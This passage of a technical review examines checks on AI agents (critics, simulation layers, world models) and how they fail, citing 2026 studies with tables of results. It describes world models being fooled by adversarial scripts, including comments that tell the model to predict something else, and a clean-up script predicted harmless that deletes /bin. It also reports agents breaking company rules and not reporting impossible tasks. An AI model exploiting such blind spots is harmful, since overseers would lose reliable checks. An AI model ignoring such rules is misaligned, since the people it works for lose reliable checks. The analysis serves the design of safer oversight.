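| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
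| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No version beat the unassisted agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. The paper's headline figure is MiniMax-M2.1's 26-point loss on HotPotQA, but the same model lost at least 30 points on GAIA. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B in ALFWorld (p = 0.014), where the unassisted agent failed almost every task. The other changes in ALFWorld are too small to distinguish from chance.

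A critic with a high AUROC ranks cases well but can still score many good runs above the threshold. In one run of HotPotQA, the critic intervened at least three times in 78 of the 100 tasks, although Qwen-3-8B alone had failed only 42, so it must have interrupted at least 36 tasks that the agent could solve by itself. The interventions recovered 7 of the 42 failures and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes. At these rates, intervening would improve results only if the agent alone failed more than 53% of tasks, well above the actual 42%.

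Better prediction would have prevented much of this harm, but the gains would still have been small because the agents seldom turned a failing run into a success, even when the warning was right. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that success on HotPotQA would rise by 4.0 to 7.7 points if the critic intervened only in runs that were going to fail.

### Why early interventions disrupt

On HotPotQA, every disruption occurred in a task that the agent completed within two steps when working alone. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, and Qwen-3-8B immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". With the critic, it received three interventions, became less certain of its answer and replied in Chinese characters instead of English. In another case, the agent had the answer at once, but an intervention led it to search, which triggered further interventions, and it ran out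 of steps without answering. MiniMax-M2.1 failed to give any answer in 3.3% of HotPotQA tasks without the critic and in 46.1% with it.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend against intervening in the first two steps, which they say recovers two or three points. But this advice may not suit tasks where agents usually go wrong early. In ALFWorld, allowing only late interventions removed Qwen-3-8B's entire gain.

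More detailed feedback helped one model and hurt another. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen-3-8B's success on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without a critic. The same change lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success from 36.7% to 24.7%.

The content of a critique probably matters more than its length. *RIPPLE* (2026) tested critiques of coding agents by restarting each agent from the same point and changing only the critique. Compared with no critique, one that identified the cause and a way to fix it raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points. A generic critique of similar length raised it by 2.2 points, and one that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2 points.

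### A 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues advise developers to test a critic on 50 to 100 tasks before switching it on. The test measures the share of tasks that fail without the critic (f), the share of those failures the critic turns into successes (r), and the share of successes it turns into failures (d). They recommend using the critic only if f exceeds d/(r + d) by a safety margin. In their 50-task pilot with Qwen-3-8B in ALFWorld, f was about 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the formula predicted a gain. In the full test, success rose by 1.1 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the version.

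This forecast is the most useful evidence for the method. When f, r and d come from the same runs as the result, the formula only restates that result and can't be wrong. The rates also don't transfer well between kinds of task. For Qwen-3-8B, the study's combined rates for HotPotQA and GAIA give a break-even failure rate of 56%. The agent failed 81% of GAIA tasks, so the formula predicts that the critic would improve success on GAIA, but the critic lowered it by 4 to 10 points.

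A 50-task pilot also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 45 tasks fail and the critic recovers five of them, the 95% Wilson interval for the recovery rate r runs from about 5% to 24%. With d at 56%, an r of 5% would raise the break-even rate to 92%, above the failure rate of 89%, and reverse the decision. So 50 tasks are enough to detect a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's but not to confirm a gain of two or three points.

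An agent can also succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next by chance, which inflates both r and d. Developers can estimate the size of this effect by running the agent twice without the check. They can also start both runs from the same point in a task, as *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) does to compare recovery attempts with carrying on.

### From critics to simulators

The break-even condition applies to any check, including a simulation layer, because it depends only on outcomes. The study's values for r and d don't apply to a simulation layer, because the study's critic interrupted runs in progress, usually with a vague warning, whereas a simulation layer can check a whole plan before the first step and report the predicted fault.

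For a layer that sends rejected plans back for one revision, the two rates can be broken down further:

r = b × s_b

d = a × (1 − s_g)

Here b is the share of bad plans that the layer rejects, and a is the share of good plans that it rejects. After revision, a rejected bad plan succeeds with probability s_b and a rejected good plan with probability s_g. Suppose the layer rejects 80% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, and the revised plans succeed 40% and 70% of the time, respectively. Then r = 0.32, d = 0.03, and the layer raises the success rate whenever the agent fails more than about 9% of the time. If the layer rejected half of the good plans, d would be 0.15, and the layer would help only if the agent failed more than about 32% of the time. If it rejected no good plans, d would be zero and it would cause no disruptions.

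A layer that only refuses plans has an r of zero, because refusing a bad plan doesn't complete the task. It can prevent damage but can't raise the success rate.

Specific feedback should help an agent recover from errors. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), interventions rescued more failed runs when the record contained visible evidence of an error that the agent could correct locally. A simulator can provide such evidence before anything goes wrong, if its prediction is right. Frequent intervention doesn't necessarily make results worse: BlackSwan, which looks for evidence against an action, rejected more than half of the actions it checked and still raised success substantially.

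A simulation layer can also predict whether intervening will help, not only whether the plan will fail. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out that intervening can help in one situation but not in another with the same risk of failure. They replayed ALFWorld runs up to a certain point and tried different actions from there. Training a score on the benefit of intervening, rather than on failure, cut its regret (the value lost compared with the best choice) from 0.51 to 0.09. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks. A simulation layer can make the same comparison by running both the original plan and the revision, and keeping the original unless the revision does better.

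Vasudev and colleagues found a similar advantage in choosing between finished runs. If a perfect judge picked the better of two runs, Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA would rise from 57.0% to 68.0%, compared with 64.7% for perfectly timed interventions. When plans have permanent effects, an agent can't carry out two of them and keep the better result, but it can finish both in a simulator.

### Whether agents use the forecasts

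Some systems let the agent decide whether to consult the simulator and what to do with its prediction. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models this choice in four tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator was a copy of the task environment, so its predictions were accurate.

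GPT-5 consulted the simulator in 21% of cases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7% and Llama-4-Maverick in nearly all. Average usage by a model fell below 1% only in a separate test with questions about images. Access to the simulator lowered average success by 4 to 8 points for six of the nine models, made no difference for one, and raised success by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Requiring the agents to simulate before acting made their results even worse.

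Qian and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to how the agents used the predictions. Agents often repeated the same actions or kept making new plans without progress. Some used the simulator only to confirm a first guess, not to compare alternatives. But in the procedure the paper describes, each simulation used up one of a limited number of turns, which may explain part of the loss. A layer that runs automatically before the agent acts doesn't use up turns, and the agent can't skip it.

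*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that always saw the forecast but could ignore it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed an action, a trained world model commented on it, and Sonnet then kept or changed the action. When comments came at every step, Sonnet changed 16% to 25% of its actions, and more changes did not mean more success. In a sample of the comments, 77% of those that led to a change had warned of a problem, compared with 29% of those that led to no change.

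Wang and colleagues therefore trained a world model to stay silent unless it expected a problem, and then to describe the problem and how to avoid it. They tested it in SciWorld and on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on copied websites:

| Help given to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SciWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| Next observation, at every step | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Path to the next subgoal, at every step | 67.6% | 74.3% |
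| Whole remaining path, at every step | 65.6% | 71.1% |
| Record of a similar solved task, no world model | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| Warnings only | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Warnings only, after further training on task results | 78.9% | 80.4% |

Much of the improvement in SciWorld may come from knowledge of the environment, since a record of one similar task helped almost as much as the first version of the warnings. The final version was also trained on whether its warnings led to success, so it learned to give warnings that were useful as well as accurate. Its results show that agents can probably use at least some forecasts. They seem to benefit most from occasional warnings that include a way to avoid the problem.

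### When a lower success rate is worth accepting

The break-even condition gives every failure the same weight. In the study by Vasudev and colleagues, a failure was a wrong answer or an unfinished task in a game, so counting successes made sense. When a failure would destroy data or injure someone, a check may be worth using even if fewer tasks succeed.

The values from the threshold formula (benefit B, loss L and cost of refusing c) show when this is so. A layer that refuses a share b of bad plans and a share a of good ones is better than no layer if

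f b (L − c) > (1 − f) a (B + c)

The left side is the loss the layer avoids, and the right side is the benefit it gives up. With f = 0.2, b = 0.8 and a = 0.1, as in the earlier gate example, the gate lowers the share of tasks that succeed from 80% to 72%. But with B = 10, L = 90 and c = 5, it raises the average value per plan from −10 to 2.4. The gate is worth using if L is above 12.5, so it suits a robot that might start a fire but not one that might put a bowl on the wrong shelf.

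Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, did a similar calculation for monitors that stop a simulated robot arm and restart the task. They set the cost of a restart at 1 and the cost of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. The break-even rate of false alarms is

(failures ÷ successes) × (cost saved per failure ÷ cost added per false alarm)

For one of the two main robots, which failed 13.7% of the time, this limit is about 0.159 × 0.227/1.24, or 2.9%, even if the monitor detects every failure immediately. Across both robots, the limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%. A real monitor on the first robot stopped 7.25% of successful attempts, so it cost more than never intervening. No monitor clearly saved money on either robot, but one monitor did in three of six tests on deliberately weakened robots, which failed more often.

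All of these failures came from running out of time, so they wasted only time. Suppose each failure would also cause damage as bad as ten restarts, and the monitor always stopped the robot before the damage happened. By the same formula, the first robot could tolerate false alarms in more than half of its successful attempts.

This argument for accepting a lower success rate holds only if the layer detects the failures that cause the damage. If it catches impossible steps but misses the metal spoon, it stops plans that would have succeeded and still lets the fire start. The warning also has to come in time. On failing attempts, the real monitor raised the alarm at step 133 of 220 on average, and an object may have fallen long before that. Running a rollout before the first step avoids this problem.

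Refusing a plan must also be safe. If a patient needs medicine at a fixed time, c may be as large as L, and a robot that withholds the medicine out of caution can do as much harm as a careless one. The layer must still refuse bad plans, even when no revisions remain.

### Time and computation

Even a check that never disrupts a plan takes time. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured the extra computation needed to check every action in simulated customer service for airlines and shops. Adding a planner and a checker multiplied the number of model calls by 1.6 to 2.2 and the amount of text processed by 2.0 to 2.8. The agents still rarely recovered after the checker blocked an action, and overall success changed by less than four points in either direction. Both models were small (9 and 20 billion parameters), and larger ones may recover more often.

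Checking less often costs less. *Prefix Executability* (2026) reports that a loop for verifying and revising plans added 14% to the text that GPT-5.4 processed and 46% to its response time on similar tasks. For Llama-4 Maverick, the increases were 7% and 8%. If a layer calls the agent again only when a prediction reveals a problem, the expected number of calls per step is

1 + p_corr + p_risk

as *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) calculates. Here p_corr is the probability that a prediction needs correcting, and p_risk is the probability that the agent has to reconsider a risky action. If these are 0.2 and 0.1, the layer adds 30% to the number of calls.

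Simulating several candidate actions slows an agent down considerably. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), an agent that did this took 6.72 seconds per step and completed 65.7% of tasks, while a ReAct agent took 0.51 seconds per step and completed 20.1%. Over 30 steps, the difference in time is more than three minutes. This delay hardly matters for a report due the next day, but prices or stock can change while an agent waits to make a purchase, and its prediction may then be out of date.

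Robots have far less time. *GlanceWAM* (2026) describes a robot controller that produces its next 16 actions in 48 milliseconds. Similar systems that wait for a prediction before acting need 1.1 to 3.8 seconds. GlanceWAM makes its predictions in the background, so the arm keeps moving while it prepares the next one. This works for predictions that guide movement, but an action that can't be undone still has to wait for the layer's approval.

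## In what ways are simulated predictions wrong?

A simulation layer can approve a bad plan or stop a good one because its simulator predicted the wrong outcome. These errors have six main causes:

- The simulator lacks a fact about the real system.
- The outcome depends on chance or on the order in which things happen.
- The plan runs a program whose running time nobody can predict without running it.
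- An outside service changes before or during the plan.
- The action has side effects in parts of the state that the simulator doesn't track.
- A trained world model has learned to expect success.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of risks and defences, distinguishes uncertainty in the environment itself, such as the outcome of a coin toss, from uncertainty caused by information the model lacks. More training data can reduce only the second kind, and it can't supply some of the missing information, such as whether someone left a spoon in the soup today.

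### Seven hundred scripts compared with real execution

In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld (35 billion parameters) and Meta's Code World Model (CWM, 32 billion), which predict what a computer's terminal will show after a command. They had a language model write 700 short scripts, 100 in each of seven categories, and ran them all in a sandbox with limits of 30 seconds and 512 MiB of memory. They then compared the results with each world model's prediction of the exact output and the exit code, which is the number a program returns when it ends (0 for success, any other number for an error).

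| What makes the scripts hard | Qwen, exit code | Qwen, output | CWM, exit code | CWM, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that looks like a familiar program but behaves differently | 100% | 91% | 90% | 31% |
| Comments that tell the model to predict something else | 100% | 96% | 99% | 55% |
| Heavy computation | 72% | 48% | 56% | 31% |
| Chance or timing | 94% | 31% | 92% | 9% |
| Recent changes to commands | 95% | 41% | 85% | 9% |
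| Dependence on the network, the clock or devices | 87% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Very long output | 87% | 25% | 26% | 16% |
| All scripts | 91% | 48% | 77% | 23% |

Qwen predicted 91% of exit codes correctly, which is only slightly better than the 87% a program would have scored by always predicting success, since 612 of the 700 scripts ended normally. CWM scored below 87%, partly because it often got stuck repeating itself on scripts with long output and never produced an exit code. The researchers also gave both models a prompt written for Qwen, which may have put CWM at a disadvantage.

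The abstract of *False Prophets* reports that attackers can cause wrong predictions up to 95% of the time. That figure matches Qwen's result on scripts that depend on the network, the clock or devices, where 5% of its predicted outputs were correct. The test required an exact match, so a predicted time one second off counted as a failure. On the same scripts, Qwen predicted the exit code correctly 87% of the time.

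The 95% measures wrong outputs, not harmful decisions. The test included no agent and no rule for accepting or refusing a script, and many wrong outputs would not have changed a decision. Imgrund and colleagues also made the scripts hard on purpose, to estimate the worst case rather than the average, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Everyday commands would probably produce fewer errors. The researchers know of no publicly available agent system that relies on this kind of world model.

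### Facts that the simulator lacks

*False Prophets* illustrates how one missing fact can lead a world model to predict that a destructive action is harmless. In its example, a script cleans up after a software build by deleting the project's bin folder. The script reads the project's location from a variable that GitHub's automated build service normally sets. The world model predicts an ordinary clean-up, which would be correct if the variable pointed to the project. But nobody has set the variable on the agent's own machine, so the shell replaces it with nothing. The path becomes /bin, which holds system programs, and the script deletes those instead.

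On GitHub's build service, the same prediction would have been correct. The error comes from applying knowledge of one kind of computer to another. A harmless command that displays the variable would reveal the problem, but the simulation layer must first flag the variable's value as uncertain.

More recent training data doesn't always prevent this kind of error. One script used a recently added option of a standard file-size command. Both world models predicted that the option would work, as it does in the new version, but the sandbox ran an older version, which rejected the option with an error.

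Text descriptions make such gaps harder to notice. In their survey, Li and colleagues point out that the plausibility of a next state described in text often depends on background facts. The description "the agent runs the clean-up script" seems complete, but the result depends on a variable the description leaves out.

A world model can also lose a fact that its input contained. Wang and colleagues note that a model may keep the information needed to predict success at a task and drop information that matters only for safety. The soup gets hot with or without the spoon, so a model that learns only to predict whether the soup will be hot can be perfectly accurate without representing the spoon.

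### Chance and timing

In another script, three processes ran at the same time, and each wrote one letter to a shared channel. The order of the letters depended on which process the operating system ran first, so it could change from run to run. The recorded run produced YXZ. Qwen predicted XYZ, the order in which the processes appear in the script, and CWM predicted a single X.

Imgrund and colleagues found that Qwen predicted the written order in several scripts of this kind. This matters for a layer that estimates the probability of success from repeated rollouts, because the estimate is reliable only if the model's predictions vary as real outcomes do. Suppose all six orders of the three letters are equally likely and a plan works only if the letters arrive in the written order. If the world model predicts that order in all 50 rollouts, the layer estimates a success rate of 100%, although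 the real rate is about 17%.

Some programs look random but produce the same numbers every time, because their random-number generator starts from a fixed value, called a seed. The world models often failed on these programs too, because predicting the output requires carrying out the generator's arithmetic exactly, which is easy for an ordinary computer but not for a language model.

Real outcomes vary, so even a perfect simulator would sometimes disagree with a particular run. To measure how much disagreement to expect, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (*WorldFailBench*, 2026) ran five robot controllers on 20 tasks in a conventional physics simulator, then repeated the runs from the same starting scenes. They recorded how often each controller failed by choosing the wrong target or step, and how often by carrying out the right one badly. These failure rates differed by an average of 6.1 percentage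 points between the two sets of runs. Seven world models predicted the same rates with average errors of 15.9 to 33.5 points, so chance accounts for only a small part of their errors.

### Running time

Some errors would remain even if the simulator had every relevant fact and nothing happened by chance. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. A method that always predicted a program's running time would also answer that question, so it can't exist either.

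A good estimate of running time is often possible for a familiar program, such as one that sorts a list of known length. But for some programs, finding out whether they finish within 30 seconds takes about as much work as running them for 30 seconds. Real running time also depends on the processor, the available memory and whatever else the computer is doing.

A world model can predict a program's answer correctly and still be wrong about how long the program takes to run. One script was meant to calculate a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Qwen predicted the correct value, 65,533, but also predicted that the script would finish within the 30-second limit. In the sandbox, it was still running after an hour. Qwen may have learned the value from its training data without calculating it. A layer that checked only the predicted answer would approve a script that could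 occupy the computer indefinitely.

Imgrund and colleagues also ran scripts for up to an hour each and asked the models to predict the running times. Both models underestimated the time in 95% of cases, often by more than 20 minutes. CWM predicted less than a second for 90% of the scripts and Qwen did so for 19%, while 21% of the scripts were still running after an hour. These figures probably describe only the 100 computation-heavy scripts, because just 75 of all 700 scripts exceeded a limit in the main test.

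Very long outputs cause a related problem, because a text-based world model has to write out everything it predicts a program will print. Given a script that prints "hello" a million times, Qwen wrote the word 18,380 times and never gave an exit code, while CWM ran out of time. Predicting a summary could avoid this error, since "prints the word a million times and ends normally" would be enough for a layer deciding whether to run the script.

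### Outside services that change

One script tested whether a network connection called eth0, a common name on Linux computers, was active. Both models predicted that it was. The sandbox had no connection with that name, so the real command printed an error message. The script still returned exit code 0 because another command came after the failed one. A layer that checked only the exit code would have recorded the prediction as correct.

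The layer could at least look up the list of connections before simulating, but other facts can change between the simulation and the action. Giving a world model the current time doesn't let it predict exactly what a clock will show when the script runs. A model of an online shop can learn how the shop responds to an order, but not whether another customer will buy the last item first.

A rule-based simulator can also be wrong when another agent changes the conditions after the prediction is made. In *AIvilization*, for example, another agent's purchase raised the market price. Checking the price just before buying leaves less time for it to change, but the prediction can still be wrong unless the seller reserves the item at that price.

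### Side effects in hidden parts of the state

A simulator may correctly predict everything an agent can see and still miss an important change elsewhere. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, studied this problem in ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage equipment, staff accounts and technical problems. Their test version had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which are programs that start automatically when certain data change.

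In their main example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. Each piece requires a certain clearance level, and the employee's level is high enough for both. Two workflows that the agent can't see then come into play:

1. When equipment changes hands and the new holder has more than three items, a workflow lowers that person's clearance by one level.
2. When a person's clearance changes, another workflow takes away any equipment that requires a higher level than the new one.

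The first assignment gives the employee too many items, so their clearance falls and they no longer qualify for equipment they already hold. The agent receives only a message that each assignment succeeded. A rule-based simulator with the single effect "the equipment now belongs to this person" would also miss this latent failure, even though that effect is correct.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict such changes without help. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a sequence of one to five actions and had to list every resulting database change, with its table, column, old value and new value. Such lists can be long. In one example, a single update produced 88 changes across four tables. The score measured how far the predicted list overlapped with the real one:

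overlap = changes on both lists / changes on at least one list

GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro predicted the complete list of changes an action would cause only 5.4% to 8.6% of the time. On average, their predicted lists overlapped with the actual lists by 18% to 22%. For example, if an action causes 88 changes and a model lists 30, of which 20 are correct, the two lists contain 98 different changes, so the overlap is 20/98, or about 20%. GPT-5.1 and Claude listed far too few changes, while Gemini listed about the right number but had no more overlap than Claude.

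These scores were low partly because an answer of "0" instead of "False" counted as wrong, and because the models didn't know the database's initial state. The models also had descriptions of the tables and some examples, but had not been able to learn the company's workflows from experience. Nobody could guess from general knowledge that a fourth piece of equipment lowers an employee's clearance, so a new employee would probably miss it too.

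In another test, agents had to complete 50 tasks, each designed so that a hidden workflow could make them break a rule. In one version, the agents saw only the ordinary response to each action. In the other, they also saw a log of every database change that followed.

| Agent | Completed, ordinary responses | Completed without breaking a rule | Completed, with change log | Completed without breaking a rule |
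|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With ordinary responses, the agents broke a rule in most tasks they completed. The log helped, but at least 48% of completed tasks still involved a violation, so missing information explains only part of the failures. The agents also lost track of people and equipment over many actions, and they generally didn't try to undo violations. None of them recognised a task that the rules made impossible, although they had been instructed to report such cases.

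The test can't reliably rank the four models because its 50 tasks came from only ten templates and each task is worth two percentage points. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may track the changes better. The high rate of violations also reflects the design of the tasks, so it doesn't show how often ordinary office work would cause violations.

A simulation layer needs the list of changes before the agent acts, but the log in this test arrived afterwards. If a company can copy its system, it could get the log in advance by rehearsing the action on the copy, because the copy would run the real workflows. The layer would then have to check all the tables for violations, including those the agent didn't edit.

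### A learned expectation of success

The terminal models were least accurate when something went wrong, as the exit-code results of Imgrund and colleagues show:

| How the script ended | Number of scripts | Qwen correct | CWM correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 612 | 97% | 88% |
| With an error | 13 | 31% | 8% |
| Exceeded the time or memory limit | 75 | 49% | 1% |

Of the 88 scripts that failed, Qwen predicted the wrong exit code for about 47. A layer that approved every script Qwen predicted would succeed could therefore let through up to 53% of the failing ones, even though Qwen's overall accuracy was 91%. The true share may be lower, because some wrong predictions may have named a different error or given no exit code.

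Imgrund and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards predicting success. The evidence is strongest for time and memory limits, but the models' poor estimates of running time could also explain those results. Only 13 scripts ended with an ordinary error, and the 95% Wilson interval for Qwen's accuracy on them runs from about 13% to 58%. Tests with robots include many more failures.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted videos with recordings of real robots and human hands. The world model receives the first camera image and the movements from a recorded run, then generates a video of the result. The tasks were picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated recordings failed, and an accurate video of those attempts had to show the failure. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of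 fruit, but the predicted video shows it picking the fruit up.

All the models predicted the movement of the robot's arm, or of the human hand, better than that of the objects. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model called IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm's position but 29.1 for the object's. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object. The arm's path follows closely from the motor commands, which the model receives as input. Whether an object moves with the arm depends on contact, which a small error in the gripper's position can change. A predicted video can therefore look convincing because the arm moves correctly, even if it shows the wrong outcome. In one drawer test, a video scored 80.8 for position but 0 for outcome because it showed the drawer still open when the real robot had closed it.

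Duan and colleagues scored the outcome of each attempt by having a vision-language model check statements such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper" against the predicted image. The overall score is the average of the scores for outcome, position and appearance. These are the results for human-operated runs on AgiBot G2, one of the two robots:

| World model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, full episode | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full episode |
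|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 63.3 |

Every model scored lower over a full episode of about two minutes than over the first 30 seconds, partly because prediction errors accumulate. GE-Sim 2.0's score fell the least, but its earlier training included the previous robot from the same maker. Its overall lead in the first 30 seconds was 19.9 points on this robot and 6.8 on the other.

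People who compared pairs of videos agreed with the scores 88% to 93% of the time, so the scores reflect visible differences. But the outcome score combines failed and successful attempts, so it doesn't show how much of the error comes from optimism. *MiraBench* (2026) tests for optimism more directly by altering a robot's actions so that they should fail. It found that world models often still predicted success, and that models with good image quality could still have this bias.

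The training data may explain part of the optimism. If a model learns mainly from successful demonstrations, a gripper that closes around a fruit in those recordings almost always ends up holding it. Duan and colleagues therefore included failed or clumsy attempts, which made up about 20% of their training recordings for AgiBot G2. That is half the share of failures in the test, so a model that had learned the training rate would still predict too many successes.

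World models can also underestimate the effect of small changes that turn success into failure. In a robot simulator, Zhang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a small change, such as turning an object, altered a controller's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. Seven world models then predicted the success rate in each scene. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%), the predicted difference was too small. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced the controller's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

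A model can understate the difference between two scenes by predicting failure in both as well as by predicting success in both, so this error isn't necessarily optimism. Because of it, checking a plan in one scene is little help in judging whether the plan would work in a slightly different one. If a camera misjudges the bottle's angle by a few degrees, the simulator may not show that the angle matters.

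The models also predicted failures at the wrong step. In a block-sorting task, one controller failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of runs and while placing a block in 16%. DreamDojo predicted 6% for grasping and 46% for placing. A layer that used these predictions as feedback would often lead the agent to correct the placement when the grasp had failed.

### What better training could remove

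Training could reduce errors from every one of the six causes, but how much it could remove differs:

| Cause | What training could improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Knowledge of common systems and versions | The settings and contents of this particular system |
| Chance and timing | Probabilities that match real frequencies | Which outcome occurs this time |
| Running time | Estimates for familiar kinds of program | Programs that have to run before anyone knows how long they take |
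| Outside services | Knowledge of typical responses | The response at the moment of the action |
| Hidden side effects | Prediction of workflows that appear in recorded data | Workflows that are new or too rare to appear in the records |
| Expectation of success | Prediction of failures like those in the training data | Failures unlike any in the training data |

The results for the 700 scripts fit this division. On code that looks like a familiar program but behaves differently, Qwen predicted 91% of outputs correctly and CWM 31%. Because Qwen avoided most of these errors, they can't be inherent in the method. On scripts that depend on the network, the clock or devices, neither model predicted more than 11% correctly, because the necessary facts weren't in the script or the training data. Giving the models current information about the system could correct some of those predictions without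 further training.

It is still uncertain whether training would help models predict hidden side effects. Gupta and colleagues argue that agents should learn a company's workflows, but they tested only general models and left training for later work. Their automated method for generating connected sequences of actions could provide the records needed for training. The model would need new records whenever the company changed a workflow.

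There is better evidence that training can reduce optimism. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested a robot world model with an additional stage of training on counterfactuals, meaning alternatives to the recorded events. Four controllers supplied 240 sequences of actions in three two-handed tasks, and people judged whether each predicted video showed success. The average error in the predicted success rates was 12.92 percentage points for the baseline model and 7.08 for the new one. A straight line fitted to the baseline's results gives

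predicted rate = 0.919 × real rate + 0.087

By this formula, the baseline predicts about 18% success when the real rate is 10%, and about 87% when the real rate is 85%. It overestimates success most where real success is rare, mainly because it shows failed grasps as completed tasks. The corresponding line for the new model is close to exact, giving about 9% and 87% for the same real rates.

When success rates are averaged over groups of runs, mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. A model could predict the right rate for a group and still be wrong about which runs succeed.

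## Why do long plans and repeated revision make predictions less reliable?

A simulator can predict almost every step correctly and still be wrong about the whole plan, because each additional step is another chance for a mistake. Each revision also gives the simulator another chance to predict a better outcome than the plan would produce, and the layer may approve that version because of the error.

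### How errors add up over a plan

Suppose a simulator predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, and its mistakes are independent. It then predicts every step of an n-step plan correctly with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.90 for 10 steps, 0.61 for 50 and 0.37 for 100.

This calculation treats each prediction as simply right or wrong. A simulator may instead predict probabilities, for example that a grasp works 91% of the time when the real figure is 90%. The total variation distance measures such differences. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to any event, which is 0.01 for the grasp. If this distance is at most e at every step, a plan of H steps satisfies

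|predicted success − true success| ≤ H × e

To see why, suppose the plan runs in the simulator and in reality side by side, with the outcomes matched as often as the probabilities allow. While both runs are in the same state, the chance that they separate at the next step is at most e, so the chance that they separate at some point in H steps is at most H × e. Runs that never separate succeed or fail together.

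With e = 0.01 and H = 20, the error can reach 0.20, so a plan with a predicted success rate of 0.95 might have a true rate of only 0.75, below a threshold of 0.85. To be sure that a prediction of 0.95 means a true rate of at least 0.85, the layer would have to limit plans to ten steps.

For very long plans, the bound stops being useful. At 200 steps it allows an error of 2, although two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the same flaw in a more general bound for rewards that accumulate over time. The standard proof adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. When two runs are compared side by side, they can separate only once, which gives a tighter limit of 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ, or 0.18 for 20 steps and 0.63 for 100.

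Both versions require e to be small in every state the plan can reach. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the total error as a sum of one-step errors along the run in the true environment. Predictions that are accurate on average in ordinary runs may therefore be inaccurate for a plan that visits unusual states.

Real plans can do better than these figures because many prediction errors don't affect the outcome. A plan to move a pillow to an armchair can still work if the simulator is wrong about which book is on the bed. A new observation also corrects earlier errors in what the agent can see.

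Predictions can become less reliable over a long plan because the simulator uses its own predictions as input. After one mistake, it has to continue from a state that may never occur in reality or in its training data, where it may be far less accurate. The robot world models in *WorldOracle* all scored lower over a full episode than over its first 30 seconds. Mistakes also come in groups, because an object that the simulator loses track of at one step is missing from every later state.

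### Plans worked out inside a world model

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues tested whether whole plans still work outside the world model. An agent first carried out a task inside the world model, which supplied all the observations after the start. The researchers then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The *consistency ratio* is the success rate of these replayed actions, divided by the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment directly. These are the averages over seven agents for the world model based on Qwen2.5-7B:

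| Environment | Success acting directly | Success inside the world model | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
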